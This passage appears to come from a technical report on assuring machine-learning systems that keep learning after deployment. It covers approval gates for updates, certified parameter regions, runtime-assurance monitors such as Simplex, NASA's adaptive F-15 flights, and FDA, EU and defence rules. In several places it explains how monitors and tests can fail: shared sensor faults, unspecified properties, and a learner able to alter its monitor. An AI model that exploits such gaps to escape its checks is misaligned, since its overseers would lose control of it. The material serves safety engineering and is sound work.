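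In *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) simulated how this could happen to diagnostic software. They measured sensitivity, the share of sick people the software identifies, and specificity, the share of healthy people it clears. They counted a change as acceptable if neither measure fell by more than five percentage points and at least one rose.

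In their harshest scenario, each proposed change made one measure 2.5 points worse and the other 1.25 points better, and the measure that got worse alternated from one change to the next. Each change met the standard on its own. After two changes, however, both measures were 1.25 points lower, and after eight they would be five points lower.

Feng and colleagues compared six approval policies in four scenarios, with 50 simulated runs of each. The table gives the average sensitivity of the last approved version, in per cent. It leaves out one of the two strict policies, whose results were almost the same as the other's.

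| Policy | Changes get steadily worse | Changes get better, then alternate | Retraining on growing data | Each change is a large improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never update | 78.8 | 69.7 | 57.4 | 68.2 |
| Approve everything | Ends up useless | 71.1 | 95.8 | 80.3 |
| Compare with the last version | 71.5 | 80.1 | 95.6 | 80.2 |
| Compare with the original | 77.9 | 74.9 | 95.8 | 80.3 |
| Compare with every approved version | 77.8 | 79.9 | 95.2 | 80.1 |

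Comparing each candidate with the last version did well in three scenarios and badly in the first, where sensitivity ended more than seven points below that of unchanged software. A company that simulated only updates intended as improvements might therefore choose this policy without seeing the problem. Comparing each candidate with the original prevents a long decline, but later versions can still lose most of the earlier gains, as in the second scenario.

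The strict policy requires a candidate to be acceptable relative to every version already approved. It also limits the expected number of bad approvals to 0.2 in any window of 15 time steps. Its result was within about a point of the best in every column, so it is the safest of the five if nobody knows what kind of changes to expect.

The steady decline is an artificial case, and Feng and colleagues think a manufacturer is unlikely to submit only bad changes. But a company trying in good faith to make its software cheaper or simpler may lose a little accuracy with each update. An update rule with faulty feedback could cause the same decline much faster.

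The strict policy failed in a simulation where changing conditions kept altering which version was better. Every candidate was worse on average than the version in use, but some looked better for a time, and the gate approved some of them. Average sensitivity over the whole period was 68.7%, compared with 71.2% for never updating. An update that tunes a vehicle for snow could similarly pass in January and be a poor choice for the rest of the year. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) addresses this case with approval rules that control the error rate while the data shift.

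Dejavu's fixed limit prevents the worst kind of gradual decline but allows a milder kind. A vehicle's failure rate could rise gradually from 0.02% to 0.1%, and every version along the way would rightly pass.

### Restricting the update itself

Testers would have less to check if they knew in advance that no update could damage a particular ability. *Provably Safe Model Updates* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to compute a region of parameter values around the tested model and certify that every model in the region still performs well enough on the original task. The system can then learn by any method. If an update takes the parameters outside the region, the software moves them back to the nearest point inside it, an operation called projection.

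The braking example from the previous section shows how this works. The vehicle brakes in an emergency with strength $w + v$, which has to be at least 0.5, and it starts with $w = 1$ and $v = 0$. One region that testers could certify is

$$0.6 \le w \le 1, \qquad -0.1 \le v \le 1$$

because even the lowest corner gives a strength of 0.5. If routine drives pull $w$ down to 0.4, projection resets it to 0.6, and the vehicle can still stop for a child.

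Regions of this shape, with a separate range for each parameter, are easy to compute but exclude many good models. The ideal setting here is $w = 0$ and $v = 1$, but any such region containing both this setting and the original one would also contain $w = 0$ and $v = 0$, where the vehicle does not brake at all.

The allowed ranges of a network's parameters form a box with too many corners to check one by one. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues instead pass the whole range of each parameter through the network, layer by layer, to calculate a worst-case bound on the output. This takes at most four times as long as running the network normally, but the bound becomes more pessimistic in deeper and wider networks. The early layers may then get such narrow ranges that they are effectively frozen.

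The guarantee holds for any new data and any training method, so even an attacker who controlled everything the system learned from could not push its performance on the old task below the certified level. But the certificate covers only average performance on the old task, and it does not cover the new task. A model certified for 90% accuracy could start to fail in every nighttime emergency if those made up less than 10% of cases.

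The certificate also includes a margin for the limited number of test examples. With 1,000 examples and 95% confidence, the worst model in the region must score about 93.9% for testers to certify 90%.

The experiments used a small network for handwritten digits and a larger one for photographs, in which only the last layer could change after the first task. Other experiments adapted classifiers of hate speech and of product reviews in several languages. The method was generally competitive with methods that reduce forgetting but offer no guarantee. However, average accuracy fell as tasks accumulated in the harder versions of the digit task, and each new task adds another region that the parameters have to stay inside. The computation also tended to let weights that hardly mattered vary widely, so the largest region was not the most useful one.

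Some requirements apply to every input of a certain kind, so they cannot be expressed as an average. In *Certified Continual Learning for Neural Network Regression*, Pham and Sun (2024) worked with a network that advises aircraft how to avoid collisions. One verified property was that the network never outputs "no conflict" within a specified range of positions and speeds. Their method attaches a certificate to each property, listing the range of values each unit may take. During retraining, the method mixes in a few examples drawn from the certificate, penalises changes that would break the certificate, and adjusts the weights if it still breaks.

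Pham and Sun report that this preserved all the verified properties on the four datasets they tried, while ordinary continual learning methods often lost some. The networks were tiny by current standards; the collision-avoidance network had six hidden layers of 50 units each. Verification becomes much harder as networks grow.

*In-Cell Learning* works with full-sized language models but guarantees something different. Companies often compress a model by storing each weight as one of 16 codes, with a shared scale for each block of weights. Many exact values round to the same code. For example, if the neighbouring stored values are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, everything between 0.25 and 0.35 becomes 0.3. The method lets each weight move only within the interval that rounds to its original code, which the paper calls a cell. A weight could move from 0.30 to 0.34 and still round to 0.3, so rounding all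 the updated weights again reproduces the released file bit for bit.

The researchers could write 83–99% of a collection of new facts into these gaps in published versions of the Qwen3 and Gemma models, the largest of which had 27 billion parameters. The check on the released codes failed only twice, in two long runs. In each, one weight out of 1.4 billion left its cell at the sixth consecutive update. Periodically rounding the model into a new file and declaring it a new major version prevented this in a matching run.

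The file on record stays the same, but the running model uses the changed weights and behaves differently. The researchers say they do not claim that the original validation still applies. In one series of six tasks, the model's score on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, fell by 13.7 points. It had lost 8.2 of those points after the first task, when the released file could still be recovered exactly.

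In-cell learning therefore guarantees a known limit on how far each weight can move and a perfect rollback, because an update can be removed by subtracting it. This is much cleaner than removing one lesson from ordinary weights. But the limit on weights does not give testers a recognisable limit on changes in behaviour, because billions of small movements can add up. The room for learning also shrinks with each update. By the end of the six-task series, the model was learning only about half as much of each new task as it had at the start.

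### Delay and properties nobody specified

Requiring each update to pass a test delays good versions as well as bad ones. In Feng and colleagues' simulation of retraining on growing data, the software ended at almost the same sensitivity under the strict policy as when every update was approved. But its average sensitivity over the whole period was 82.5% under the strict policy, compared with 92.2% when every update took effect immediately. Patients would have had clearly worse software for most of that time under the strict policy. Delay does the most harm in scenarios like this one, where new versions are usually better.

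The wait also depends on how long it takes to learn whether a version was right. Feng and colleagues mention a blood test for cancer whose accuracy researchers judge by whether a doctor diagnoses the disease within 30 months. A gate that required complete results could approve a new version only once every 30 months.

For the army, 3,700 clean drives would take five trial vehicles 37 days at 20 drives a day each. The whole fleet could finish them in two days, but the trial would no longer be limited to a few vehicles. If the update teaches the vehicles to recognise a new kind of ambush, either delay may lead to more deaths than the update's faults would. A vehicle without a radio link can train a copy, run stored tests and compare the two versions on its own camera images, but it cannot try the result on other vehicles.

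Even a slow gate, like the component contracts described earlier, covers only what somebody thought to specify. Dejavu's test limits cost and ignores reward, so a candidate that stayed parked would pass easily. A test of arrival times on dirt roads would catch the vehicle that avoids brown surfaces, but only someone who already partly suspected the fault would think of that test.

Adding more tests makes a good update more likely to fail one by chance. If a good update has a 5% chance of failing each of 20 independent tests, it will fail at least one of them 64% of the time. Testers then have to loosen each test, collect more data or reject most good updates.

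The trial on a few vehicles offers the best chance of finding a fault that no test covers, because a soldier may notice a strange detour without being told to look for one. But this helps only if a vague objection can stop a release, and such an objection did not stop OpenAI's GPT-4o update.

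## Limiting what a learning system can do while it runs

An update gate stops a bad version only if somebody thought of the right test. Engineers who use runtime assurance expect that bad versions will sometimes run, and they limit the harm those versions can do. A small, fixed monitor checks the learning component's commands. If a command could take the machine outside the limits engineers have set, the monitor switches control to a simple backup controller.

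The US Air Force already uses such a system with human pilots. In May 2016, a student flying an F-16 over Arizona passed out during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) reports that the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Its ground-collision avoidance system then rolled the wings level and pulled up, recovering the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The system did this without any information about why the aircraft was diving, so the same approach can work when a neural network gives the commands.

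The computer scientist Lui Sha pioneered this design under the name Simplex. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), Simplex was originally meant for testing new controllers on safety-critical machines and updating control systems while they were running. Dynamic learning poses much the same problem, except that no engineer writes the updates.

### When the monitor takes over

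The monitor has to act before the machine breaks a limit. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall, traveling at 100 miles per hour. The car has not hit anything yet, but its brakes can no longer prevent a crash. They define the constraint set as all states that currently break no rule. The safe set is smaller and contains only the states from which the controller can keep obeying the rules.

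Suppose a learning controller flies an uncrewed aircraft that must stay at least 500 feet above the ground. The backup controller pulls up and levels off. The aircraft is descending at $v$ feet per second, the backup takes effect after a delay of $\tau$ seconds, and the pull-up then reduces the descent rate by $a$ feet per second every second. The monitor must switch at or above the height

$$h = 500 + v\tau + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

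The second term is the height lost during the delay, and the third is the height lost in the pull-up. With $\tau = 1$ and $a = 40$, the results are:

| Descent rate (feet per second) | Lost during the delay (feet) | Lost in the pull-up (feet) | Switching height (feet) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 125 | 725 |
| 200 | 200 | 500 | 1,200 |
| 300 | 300 | 1,125 | 1,925 |

This assumes a constant descent rate during the delay. But the learner's last command still applies during that second and might steepen the dive. If the aircraft's descent rate can increase by at most 40 feet per second in that time, an aircraft descending at 200 feet per second would lose up to 220 feet during the delay and 720 in the pull-up. The monitor would have to switch at 1,440 feet. The extra 240 feet are calculated from the aircraft's physical limits, so they are enough regardless of what the learner has learned.

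The monitor repeats this calculation many times a second and lets the learner's commands through as long as the aircraft is high enough. Engineers also need a rule for when to return control to the learner. If the learner got control back as soon as the aircraft was one foot above the switching height, it could dive again immediately, and the two controllers would keep alternating.

### What certifiers approve

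Certifiers have to examine the monitor, the backup and the switch, along with assumptions about the aircraft and its sensors, but they do not have to certify the learner. Hobbs and colleagues point out that this verification does not get harder as the main controller grows more complex, and that engineers need not repeat it when that controller changes. The altitude guarantee therefore applies to $\theta_{50}$ as well as $\theta_0$, which a test of $\theta_0$ alone could not establish.

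*Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) sets out the conditions for such a guarantee. The monitor must never approve an unsafe action. The machine must start in a state from which the backup has a safe action, and that action must lead to another such state. Every action then either has the monitor's approval or comes from the backup, so every action is safe. The proof does not depend on how the learner works.

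The protection still depends on the assumptions about the machine. If ice on the wings halves the strength of the pull-up, from 40 to 20 feet per second squared, an aircraft descending at 200 feet per second needs 1,000 feet to level off instead of 500. If it switches to the pull-up at 1,200 feet and loses 200 feet during the delay, it would level off at ground level.

The learner must also be unable to alter the monitor, the backup or the switching height. This is easy to arrange when learning changes only a few weights, but if the system can rewrite its own code, the monitor must run on a computer that the system cannot write to.

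The guarantee does not cover the quality of what the system has learned. An aircraft that has learned to circle uselessly at 2,000 feet would never trigger the monitor. Hobbs and colleagues say that runtime assurance is sometimes inappropriate and is no substitute for having some confidence in the main controller.

### NASA's flights with a learning network

In early 2006, NASA's Intelligent Flight Control System project began flight tests of a neural network that learned during flight. The aircraft was a heavily modified F-15 with canards, small extra wings ahead of the main ones. NASA wanted to know whether the network could help a pilot control a damaged aircraft.

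An ordinary controller turned the pilot's commands into movements of the control surfaces, and the network only added corrections in pitch, roll and yaw. The network had just 23 weights, which an adaptation law similar in principle to the one described earlier could adjust 80 times a second.

Engineers set a maximum size for each weight. They also added dead zones, so that small errors produced no learning. They set each dead zone at 120% of the errors a healthy aircraft produced in moderately aggressive manoeuvres (Bosworth and Williams-Hayes, 2007, *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project*).

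The team worried most about a hardover, a sudden command that moves a control surface a long way and holds it there. The network ran on a single processor, so one fault could cause a hardover. The conventional control laws and the safety monitors ran on separate computers with four redundant channels.

The first monitor disengaged the network when the aircraft exceeded a fixed limit, such as a maximum acceleration. Larson, Burken and colleagues, in *Implementation of an Adaptive Controller System from Concept to Flight Test*, describe a simulated hardover in pitch. The monitor triggered at 6 g (six times the force of gravity), too late to stop the aircraft's momentum from carrying it to about 10.5 g.

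The team then added a "floating limiter", which checked how the network's commands were changing, not how the aircraft was moving. It placed a window around the current command that could move only slowly. The command could change quickly inside the window, but if it kept changing in the same direction, it would soon reach the edge. The limiter then held the command there, stopped the network from learning and started a timer. If the command stayed at the edge for a fraction of a second, the conventional controls took over. In simulation, this kept the acceleration to about 2.3 g.

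The damage was simulated too. In some flights, software froze the left stabilator, one of the two horizontal tail surfaces that control pitch and roll. A pitch command then produced half the usual pitching effect and a strong unwanted roll. In others, software made the canards respond wrongly to changes in the aircraft's angle to the airflow, which made the aircraft less stable.

The network helped more with the canard fault. Engineers measure stability partly by phase margin, which is roughly the extra lag a control loop can tolerate before it becomes unstable. Bosworth's *Flight Results of the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Aircraft* reports that, for the most severe fault flown with the network on, the margin was 17 degrees without the network and 46 degrees with it. But the network's weights did not settle. When the pilot repeated a test manoeuvre, the network increased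 the gain further, which reduced the safety margin at high frequencies. The learning signal did not measure that margin, so the network would have responded only once oscillations began.

Results with the frozen tail surface were mixed. Two pilots flew in formation and rated the handling on a scale from 1 (best) to 10 (worst). Pitch response generally improved, but one pilot experienced oscillations in roll and gave a rating of 7 in two of the three fault settings. Bosworth and Williams-Hayes traced the problem to a weight that fed roll commands into pitch. Another weight could have corrected it, but that weight did not adapt because the roll errors were too small to leave its dead zone, a limit meant to prevent unnecessary learning.

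The pilots learned as well. On his first attempt with the frozen surface and no network, one pilot rated two parts of the task 6 and 5. On a later date he rated both 3. The ratings therefore partly measure how much practice a pilot had.

In *Flight Test Comparison of Different Adaptive Augmentations of Fault Tolerant Control Laws*, Burken, Hanson and colleagues report flights with a revised network that had different inputs and smaller dead zones, and learned more slowly during abrupt manoeuvres. With the frozen surface, the average rating for precise formation flying, where lower is better, was 4 without a network, 5 with the original one and 3 with the revised one. The improvement is plausible but rests on few ratings.

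Bosworth reports in *F-15 IFCS* that the only safety disengagements up to that point came from very aggressive pilot inputs. These flights therefore gave the team experience of unnecessary disengagements but did not test the limiter against a runaway network. The roll oscillations apparently stayed within the limiter's bounds. Automatic disengagement was still a clear advance on the X-15, whose pilot had to switch off the adaptive controller himself.

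### Keeping the learner in control

In a traditional Simplex system, the backup controller stays in control permanently once it takes over, according to *Neural Simplex Architecture* (2019). One unsafe command from the neural controller can therefore end its use. The 2019 design retrains the neural controller after a handover and can later return control to it. Its case studies include an artificial pancreas and a ground rover crossing an obstacle field.

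This makes each handover a source of feedback, but engineers have to be careful what the learner learns from it. If the aircraft dives, the backup rescues it, and the training data record only that it reached its destination safely, the learner may become more likely to dive. Engineers need to record in the data that the backup took over, and preferably count this as a failure.

The backup can also be a neural network. In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) use checks while the system runs instead of proving in advance that the backup is safe. In one case study, this prevented collisions in groups of simulated F-16s even though the neural controllers sometimes gave unsafe commands.

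More recent work tries to make interventions less drastic. Bansal and colleagues build on a system for self-driving vehicles whose monitor detects obstacles with a laser scanner and conventional geometry. It guarantees detection when an obstacle's height $y$ and distance $x$ satisfy

$$y \ge kx + b$$

where $k$ and $b$ depend on the scanner and the detection method. Suppose $k$ is 0.01 and $b$ is 0.2 metres. A heap of branches half a metre high is then certain to be detected within 30 metres. A vehicle that takes half a second to react and brakes at 5 metres per second squared can stop in that distance from up to 15 metres per second. At higher speeds the guarantee no longer covers such a heap, even if the learned camera system usually recognises one much further away.

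In the earlier system, the monitor could only stop the vehicle. In the new one, the monitor first sends the violated limit back to the learning component and requests another action. If the vehicle can steer safely around the branches, it keeps going. Otherwise the backup stops it.

### Evidence collected during use

DARPA also started a programme on this problem, Assured Autonomy. In the announcement carried by I-Connect007, its manager, Sandeep Neema, said that existing assurance methods assume deployed systems "do not learn and evolve". This fairly describes approval based on a finished design and a set of tests, but it is slightly too broad, because engineers had proposed Simplex partly for updates during operation.

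The programme aimed to develop tools that provide evidence that a system meets explicit safety and functional goals, and to let that evidence change as the system changes. The announcement contains no results.

A runtime monitor could supply some of this changing evidence. If a vehicle's backup took over on one drive in 1,000 in the first month and ten in 1,000 in the third, the vehicle or its surroundings have changed, and testers have a reason to investigate. Zheng and colleagues also propose using failures found in testing to set the monitor's thresholds.

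To find out why the handovers increased, testers need records from inside the system. The Department of Defense uses the term "cognitive instrumentation" for software that records what the system perceives, how it represents its surroundings and how it chooses a plan, both during tests and in operation. These records are meant to help testers distinguish between coding errors, poor algorithms, insufficient training data and faulty sensors.

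In the simplified vehicle from the first section, such a record might show that the camera correctly identified a dirt track and that the track's penalty had risen from 2 to 5. Testers would then know that the detour came from learning rather than a broken camera. They could find the brown-surface habit this way even though it never triggers a collision monitor.

A real network is harder to read because few of its internal values have labels. The department acknowledges that the volume of records may be overwhelming, that the records may not explain an AI-based component, and that resources for this kind of instrumentation are lacking. Learning adds another difficulty because updates may change the meaning of an internal signal after testers have worked it out in $\theta_0$, while the recording software keeps the old label.

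### Where runtime assurance fails

Many harms have no boundary as simple as a minimum altitude. No single sentence marks the point at which a chatbot becomes too flattering, and a coding agent that leaks a file may use the same commands as one doing legitimate work. The Department of Defense says that defining a safety boundary with many dimensions and checking it in real time is a significant challenge. Its guidebook describes runtime assurance as a deterministic "wrapper", but also suggests that machine learning may help detect anomalies. A learned detector could catch behaviour that nobody wrote a rule for, but the monitor would no longer be simple and testers would have another model to assess.

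A safe backup may not exist either. A ground vehicle can usually stop, but stopping is dangerous on a railway crossing or under enemy fire. NASA could fall back on the F-15's conventional controls because the damage was only simulated in software. On a badly damaged aircraft, the monitor might return control to the same conventional controls that the network was supposed to help.

Frequent handovers defeat the purpose of a learner. If a monitor makes ten checks a second and one in 10,000 gives a false alarm, the backup takes over about every 17 minutes. Bansal and colleagues note that cautious monitors can reduce performance substantially even when the learning component has no faults. In some of NASA's simulations, Larson and colleagues found the floating limiter "too efficient" because it disengaged the network almost immediately. This happened with the largest simulated faults, where the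 network's help would have been most valuable. The problem disappeared when the team used recorded inputs from a human pilot instead of preprogrammed ones.

The monitor and the learner can also fail together if they rely on the same faulty sensor. Suppose both use an altimeter that reads 800 feet too high, and the monitor switches to the backup when the altimeter shows 1,200 feet. The aircraft is then actually at 400 feet. At a descent rate of 200 feet per second, it needs 700 feet for the delay and the pull-up, so it hits the ground even though the monitor and the backup worked as designed.

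Wang and colleagues warn of similar common-mode failures when parts of an AI system share data or internal representations. If the learner fails on one drive in 1,000 and the monitor independently misses one failure in 1,000, both fail on about one drive in a million. But if a sensor fault causes a tenth of the learner's failures and also blinds the monitor, both fail on at least one drive in 10,000, which is 100 times as often.

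The design by Bansal and colleagues lets the monitor use some learned outputs, such as lane positions, under stated conditions. One condition concerns independence, but two functions that use the same sensor can still count as independent if neither depends on the other's output. Engineers therefore have to check separately for shared sensor faults. A second sensor of a different kind would help, though thick dust can blind a camera and a laser scanner at once.

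## How regulators and developers approve systems that change

A developer with a sound update gate and a reliable monitor still needs permission to deploy a learning system. A regulator can approve one version and require a new application after every important change, approve a version together with a range of later changes, or approve the process that produces new versions and accept all the versions that result. Most regulators start by approving a specific version and differ mainly in how much change they allow afterwards.

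| Field | What the approval covers | Position on learning in use |
|---|---|---|
| Medical devices in the United States | One version, plus changes the maker listed in advance and a method for testing them | Possible in principle, but no device had approval for it by November 2024 |
| Civil aviation | One version of a design | Outside the main guidance |
| High-risk AI in the European Union | One version, plus changes the provider described in advance | Allowed, with a duty to control feedback loops |
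| US autonomous weapons | One version, with more tests after any change | Not banned, but every change calls for testing |

### Medical devices and changes planned in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) evaluates a medical device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely the same, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026). A maker that later changes the device in a way that could affect its safety or effectiveness generally has to apply again, so making such a change every month would mean 12 applications a year.

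In December 2022 Congress gave makers an alternative, the predetermined change control plan, in which a maker describes future changes as part of its original application. If the FDA authorises the plan along with the device, the maker can make those changes without applying again. Plans are optional, and the FDA may authorise a device without its plan if problems with the plan remain.

The FDA's current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025), is not binding. It recommends that a plan describe the changes, the methods for developing, testing and introducing them, and their likely impact. The December 2024 version recommends the same three parts and explains what belongs in each.

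In one FDA example reported by Healthcare Dive, software in an intensive care unit reads a patient's heart, blood pressure and oxygen signals and sounds an alarm when the patient becomes unstable. In the description of modifications, the maker might propose retraining the model on more data to reduce false alarms without missing more unstable patients. The FDA wants this description to contain only a limited number of specific changes that the maker can test.

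The modification protocol describes how the maker will collect new data, retrain the system, test its performance, release the update and tell users about it. The maker has to set the pass marks beforehand and keep the test data separate from the training data.

The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change and of all the changes together. FDA officials said in a January 2025 webinar that the assessment should compare each modified version with the unmodified device. Feng and colleagues found in simulations that this comparison prevents a long decline but can still let later versions lose most of the earlier gains.

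If the retrained alarm passes its tests, the maker updates the label, informs users and releases the alarm. To make the software predict instability before it begins, the maker has to apply again, because the earlier version could not do that. The maker of a tool that helps doctors assess skin lesions could add support for new cameras under a plan, but would need a new application to offer the tool to patients.

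The maker decides whether a change fits the plan and records its reasons. The FDA does not intend to review such changes again, even when the maker later applies for something else. This saves a great deal of work, but the agency approves a method once and then relies on the maker to follow it.

### Medical devices that update automatically

The plans can include automatic changes, which the software makes without a person reviewing or deciding on them. StarFish Medical notes that the 2025 guidance covers these as "continuous learning". In the 2024 version, the FDA acknowledges that they add complexity and suggests that makers set limits, or guardrails, on what the software may change. For the alarm, a guardrail might keep its threshold within a fixed range, or stop the software from installing a retrained model that misses too many unstable patients in a stored set of cases.

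A plan also has to state how often devices will be updated and whether they will all get the same update. Updates that differ between sites are much harder to test. Suppose each hospital's alarm adapts to its own patients, and the plan requires it to detect more than 95% of unstable patients. To show this with 95% confidence, a new version would have to detect 59 unstable patients in a row, since $0.95^{59}$ is just under 0.05. A unit with ten such patients a month would need about six months of cases to test a single update.

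A maker that pooled cases from 100 such units would have enough in two days, but most would come from other hospitals, and a local update is meant to suit one hospital's patients. The plan for an alarm like this could therefore allow continuous updates even though one hospital would supply enough evidence for only two a year.

In November 2024, Jessica Paulsen, the FDA's associate director for digital health, told an advisory committee that the agency had not authorised any adaptive AI device, according to Healthcare Dive. That may well still be true. In June 2026 the Congressional Research Service put the number of authorised AI devices at about 1,450 and mentioned none that keeps learning by itself. *Q2 2026 AI/ML FDA Clearances and De Novos* (2026), by the consultancy Innolitics, counted 86 new authorisations between April and June, of which 12 referred to a change control plan. Such a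 plan can cover retraining that engineers do by hand, so those 12 authorisations are not evidence of learning in use.

Kim (2026) argues that regulating medical AI as a device is a critical error, partly because the law relies on a theory of equivalence that does not suit machine learning. Most AI devices reach the market after the maker shows that its product is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale. If the older product has been changing under a plan, the maker of the new one needs to know which version to match.

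The FDA uses the version it cleared before any of those changes as the point of comparison. That version is fixed, though perhaps no hospital still uses it. A changed version can become the point of comparison only after the FDA has cleared it in a later application. This rule settles the practical question but does not answer Kim's larger objection, because two products that are equivalent on the day of approval can learn different things afterwards.

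Oversight is weaker after approval. Congress has told the FDA to report on whether it needs new powers to monitor how AI devices perform in use. The law firm Hogan Lovells, in *AI as health care*, lists new frameworks for evaluating real-world performance among the agency's 2026 priorities and describes them as yet to come.

### Civil aviation and learning in flight

Aviation authorities approve a type design, and every aircraft of that type must conform to it. If a model's weights are part of the design, an aircraft that changes them in flight no longer clearly matches what the authority approved.

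The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 Machine Learning Applications* (2024) covers models that finish learning before approval and excludes those that keep learning in operation. The agency asks for "learning assurance", evidence that the developers have found and corrected errors in the data and the training, and that the finished model works on cases it has not seen. Much of this evidence concerns the development process, but that process ends with a frozen model.

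The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) treats "learned" AI, which is static, and "learning" AI, which changes in operation, as separate problems. It favours starting with simpler, lower-risk uses. SAE International and EUROCAE, which write aviation standards, planned the first issue of their joint machine learning standard, ARP6983/ED-324, for models trained offline.

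None of this makes learning in flight illegal. A manufacturer could propose its own way of showing that such a system is safe, and authorities can set special conditions for designs the existing rules did not foresee. But the manufacturer would have to persuade the authority without an agreed method, which gives it a strong reason to freeze the model. NASA could fly its learning network because the F-15 was a research aircraft with a specially trained crew and no passengers.

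The caution is reasonable because certifiers of airliners rely on evidence about how engineers developed the software, and no such evidence exists for an update made in flight. Airlines can still collect data in the air, retrain on the ground and seek approval for a new version. But they would not get what NASA was looking for, a controller that adapts to damage before the pilot can land.

Even a single version is hard to approve thoroughly. The Department of Defense describes a team that was about to fly an uncrewed aircraft controlled by a neural network. After the aircraft had gone through the mandatory airworthiness and safety processes, the team did a further hazard analysis of how the people, software and aircraft control one another. The team found 50 more safety-critical issues, including unclear handovers between human and machine, and made 49 changes to its test procedures.

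### The European Union's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets its strictest duties for high-risk systems, such as those that rank job applicants or assess people's credit. A provider must put a high-risk system through a conformity assessment before selling it and, under Article 43(4), must repeat the assessment after a substantial modification.

The same article makes an exception for systems that continue to learn. A change does not count as a substantial modification if the provider determined it in advance, at the first assessment, and described it in the technical documentation. The provider must also document how the system will keep meeting the Act's requirements as it changes.

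Suppose a recruitment tool updates its weights every month. The provider might document that the tool will learn only from completed job trials, keep the same inputs, and have an error rate below 10% for every group of applicants. An update with an error rate of 8% for every group would need no new assessment. If the rate were 12% for any group, the update would fall outside the documented changes, and the provider would have to withdraw it or consider whether it is a substantial modification.

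This resembles the FDA's plans, except that for most of the high-risk uses listed in the Act, including recruitment, the provider does the assessment itself. The same company can therefore decide how far its system may change, judge whether that range is acceptable and later judge whether the system has stayed inside it. Public authorities can inspect the documents and act against a provider that gets this wrong, but usually after the system is in use.

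Article 15(4) requires providers of systems that learn in use to eliminate the risk that biased outputs will influence future inputs, or reduce it as far as possible, and to take measures against any such feedback loops that remain. This duty applies even to changes that the provider planned in advance.

The recruitment tool could easily create such a loop. Suppose 100 people apply from each of two colleges, and half of each group could do the job well. The tool starts with a slight bias toward the first college, so the employer tries out 40 applicants from there and ten from the second. Half of those tried out from each college succeed, which gives 20 good employees from the first and five from the second. If the tool learns from the number of good employees, it will rate the first college four times as highly, and next year it will recommend even fewer people from the second.

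Here the provider could fix the problem by using the success rate, which is 50% for both colleges. If the employer tries out nobody from the second college, the problem is harder to fix because there is no rate to calculate. The vehicle that avoided brown roads had the same difficulty. The provider could have the employer try out a few applicants at random, though this costs money and some employers will not like it.

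Neither article has been tested in practice, because the high-risk duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amending law has postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws. The Act exempts systems used exclusively for military purposes, so it would not cover the army's vehicle.

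### Weapons and testing after acceptance

The main US policy on autonomous weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which the department reissued in January 2023. It does not apply to an unarmed supply vehicle, but would apply if the army gave the same vehicle a gun that could select targets and fire at them.

The directive requires further verification and testing after any change to a weapon that has been through initial operational testing, to ensure that critical safety features have not degraded. Testers repeat earlier software tests, with automated tools where feasible, and look for new operating states. Some autonomous weapons also need approval from senior officials before development and again before use. That approval does not carry over to a variant whose algorithms, missions, surroundings or targets differ so much that its performance is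 fundamentally different.

The directive has no equivalent of the FDA's plan, which lets a developer get a range of changes approved in advance. Read literally, the directive would require five rounds of testing a day for a weapon that updates five times a day. But it does not specify how extensive each round must be, so an automatic check of a few safety features might be enough for a small update.

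Operating states are also a poor guide to what a weapon has learned. A simple weapon might have three states: searching, tracking and waiting for permission to fire. An update could change what the weapon tracks without adding a state or changing their order. Testers would miss this change if they only looked for new states, so they have to rely mostly on the repeated safety tests.

The Department of Defense's guidebook on autonomous systems recommends continuous testing, in which one team tests a system from early development until it leaves service, instead of different teams testing it in separate rounds. The team automates what it can, runs simulations, connects real hardware to them and monitors systems in the field. The department says this ensures that updates do not introduce new problems, but that claim is too strong because tests can miss problems.

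The department is more cautious about the practical limits. It notes that contracts may not provide for years of testing, that testing gets harder as systems become more complex, and that current policy does not always support it. It also concedes that hoping to combine the developer's tests, the military's tests and operator training "may be optimistic".

Post-acceptance testing happens after the military has accepted a system. The department expects future autonomous systems to need it because complete testing beforehand is often impossible and many of the worst failures are rare. A vehicle that fails dangerously on one drive in 10,000 would have a 74% chance of completing 3,000 test drives without such a failure. A fleet of 100 such vehicles, each making 20 drives a day, would have one about every five days.

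The methods include recording data from every vehicle, repeating difficult scenarios and employing red teams, who try to make the system fail. If the fleet's software is frozen, investigators can examine any vehicle to find the fault, but software that keeps learning may have changed several times before they arrive. Each vehicle in a learning fleet therefore also needs to save a copy of its software when something goes wrong.

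The department's explanation of how this helps with dynamic learning is rather confusing. The department writes that monitoring during post-acceptance testing will "enable dynamic learning from real-world performance". This treats monitoring as a way for the system to learn, but testers need it to check what the system has learned. The FDA's rule that makers keep training and test data separate would be just as useful here.

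### Keeping the safety argument up to date

Someone has to explain why the results of these tests justify using the system. An assurance case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Developers begin with a general claim and break it into smaller ones until they can support each with evidence. They also record defeaters, which are reasons why a claim might be false, and answer them.

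For the learning vehicle, part of the case might look like this:

| Claim | Evidence | What would reopen it |
|---|---|---|
| The first version fails on less than 0.1% of drives | 3,000 clean test drives | New terrain or a new season |
| No update can weaken emergency braking too far | A certified range for the braking parameters | A change to the update rule |
| The monitor stops the vehicle before a collision | A proof and a series of braking tests | Worn brakes or a heavier load |
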